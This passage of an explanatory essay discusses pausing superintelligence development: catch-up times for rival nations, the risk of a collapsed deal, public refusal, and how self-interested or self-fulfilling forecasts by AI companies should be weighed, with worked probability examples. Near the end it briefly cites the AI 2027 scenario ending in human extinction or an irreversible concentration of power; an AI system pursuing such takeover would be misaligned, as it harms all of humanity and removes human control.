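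A delay also affects who builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, another country might reach the frontier in a couple of years. In Plan A, the two governments let other companies and countries catch up so that no single company or president controls the most capable AI. Having several competing builders could make a dictatorship less likely, but more builders would have to follow the rules.

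Kokotajlo warns that a failed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal. Chip production would continue during the delay, so if the race restarted, companies might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. The next stage of AI development could then go much faster than it would have without the deal. He therefore wants an agreement to destroy the data centers built after the deal if it collapses. That would be difficult to carry out, because each side would want those data centers most when the deal collapsed.

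People might also change their minds about building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on building it until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Research might lead to scientific agreement, but the public could still refuse.

Plan A could make such a refusal more or less likely. By 2037 in the scenario, AI has cured various diseases and made people rich, though only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. People who already had these benefits might see little reason to risk going further, or they might have come to depend on AI and trust its advice to continue. Astral Codex Ten argues that each extra year of delay also leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might prevent, and concludes that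 a delay of decades is justified but one of centuries is not.

A pause can therefore prevent superintelligence altogether, but only if people never meet the condition or decide against going ahead, and also keep enforcing the pause. For example, if there is a 40 percent chance that they never meet the condition or decide against going ahead, and a 50 percent chance that they then keep enforcing the pause, the chance that it becomes permanent is 20 percent. Anyone who says a slowdown changes only the date assumes that this chance is zero.

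### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

What people do during a delay depends partly on whether they believe superintelligence is coming regardless. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that this belief is a source of power. His essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which investors fund companies because AGI seems near, researchers join those companies because the future seems to be there, and governments hold back regulation to protect domestic champions. Other kinds of AI lose money and talent. The resources the prediction attracts then bring it closer to being true, whether or not it was accurate to begin with.

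O'Sullivan also thinks the belief protects the companies that promote it. If people believe superintelligence is inevitable and dangerous, a company can present itself as the responsible builder and treat public debate as a luxury. He takes the executives' claim that nobody can stop progress to mean "you can't stop us". He argues that governments meanwhile neglect harms that AI already causes, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

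His account of how money and talent follow expectations is plausible, but some of his evidence is weak. He points out that for decades researchers have expected human-level AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to justify investment but too distant for them to be held accountable. Many forecasts are now much shorter, so the developers making them will soon be shown right or wrong. He also complains that American, British and European rules single out powerful future systems, but those rules suggest that belief in superintelligence can lead governments to restrict AI companies as well as to leave them alone.

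The main reply is that a forecast can be sincere, useful to the forecaster, and correct. A company that sells flood barriers profits from flood warnings, but the warnings may still be right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes a middle position. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares, and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He also argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable.

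Self-interest makes a forecast weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose we start with even odds that superintelligence is near. If an independent expert has a 90 percent chance of predicting it when it is near and a 10 percent chance when it isn't, the prediction should raise our estimate to 90 percent. If a company has a 90 percent chance of predicting it when it is near and a 60 percent chance when it isn't, the same prediction should raise our estimate only to 60 percent. Any further increase has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, such as measurements of what its models can do.

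A forecast that affects its own outcome can still be accurate. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving by some date if nobody expects it, and that chance rises by 6 points for every 10 points of probability people assign to it. If everyone believed a forecast of 90 percent, the true chance would be 74 percent, and if everyone believed a forecast of 10 percent, it would be 26 percent. Only a forecast of 50 percent would be accurate, because the true chance would also be 50 percent if everyone believed it.

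If people respond more sharply, more than one forecast can be self-consistent. Suppose investors and governments race whenever they think superintelligence is more likely than not, and that the chance is 80 percent if they race and 20 percent if they don't. Forecasts of 80 percent and 20 percent would then each be correct if people believed them. Those who convinced the world that superintelligence was coming would turn out to be right, and would be partly responsible for it. Believing a forecast can lead people to fund more chips and researchers, but it can't remove a technical limit.

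Some statements by AI executives suggest that such beliefs affect their decisions. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has said he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen even without him. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Amodei likewise favored trying to slow down if other countries did.

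These statements are weaker evidence than observed decisions. Musk may have wanted to build AI anyway and used the belief as a convenient justification, and an executive can safely promise to pause under conditions that seem unlikely to arise. Hassabis and Amodei were also describing a belief about what their rivals will do now, which is the reasoning behind the race, rather than a belief that superintelligence must come eventually. Someone could believe that superintelligence must come eventually and still agree to a long pause, as some supporters of Plan A do.

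A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and the AI Futures Project then proposed a way to avoid both. If governments adopted the plan, the group's early dates for superintelligence would turn out wrong. Readers might then conclude that the forecasters had exaggerated, although the warning might have come true without a slowdown. But the group's recent forecasts assume no substantial slowdown, so a slowdown wouldn't refute them, and people could still judge them by how fast AI improved until then.
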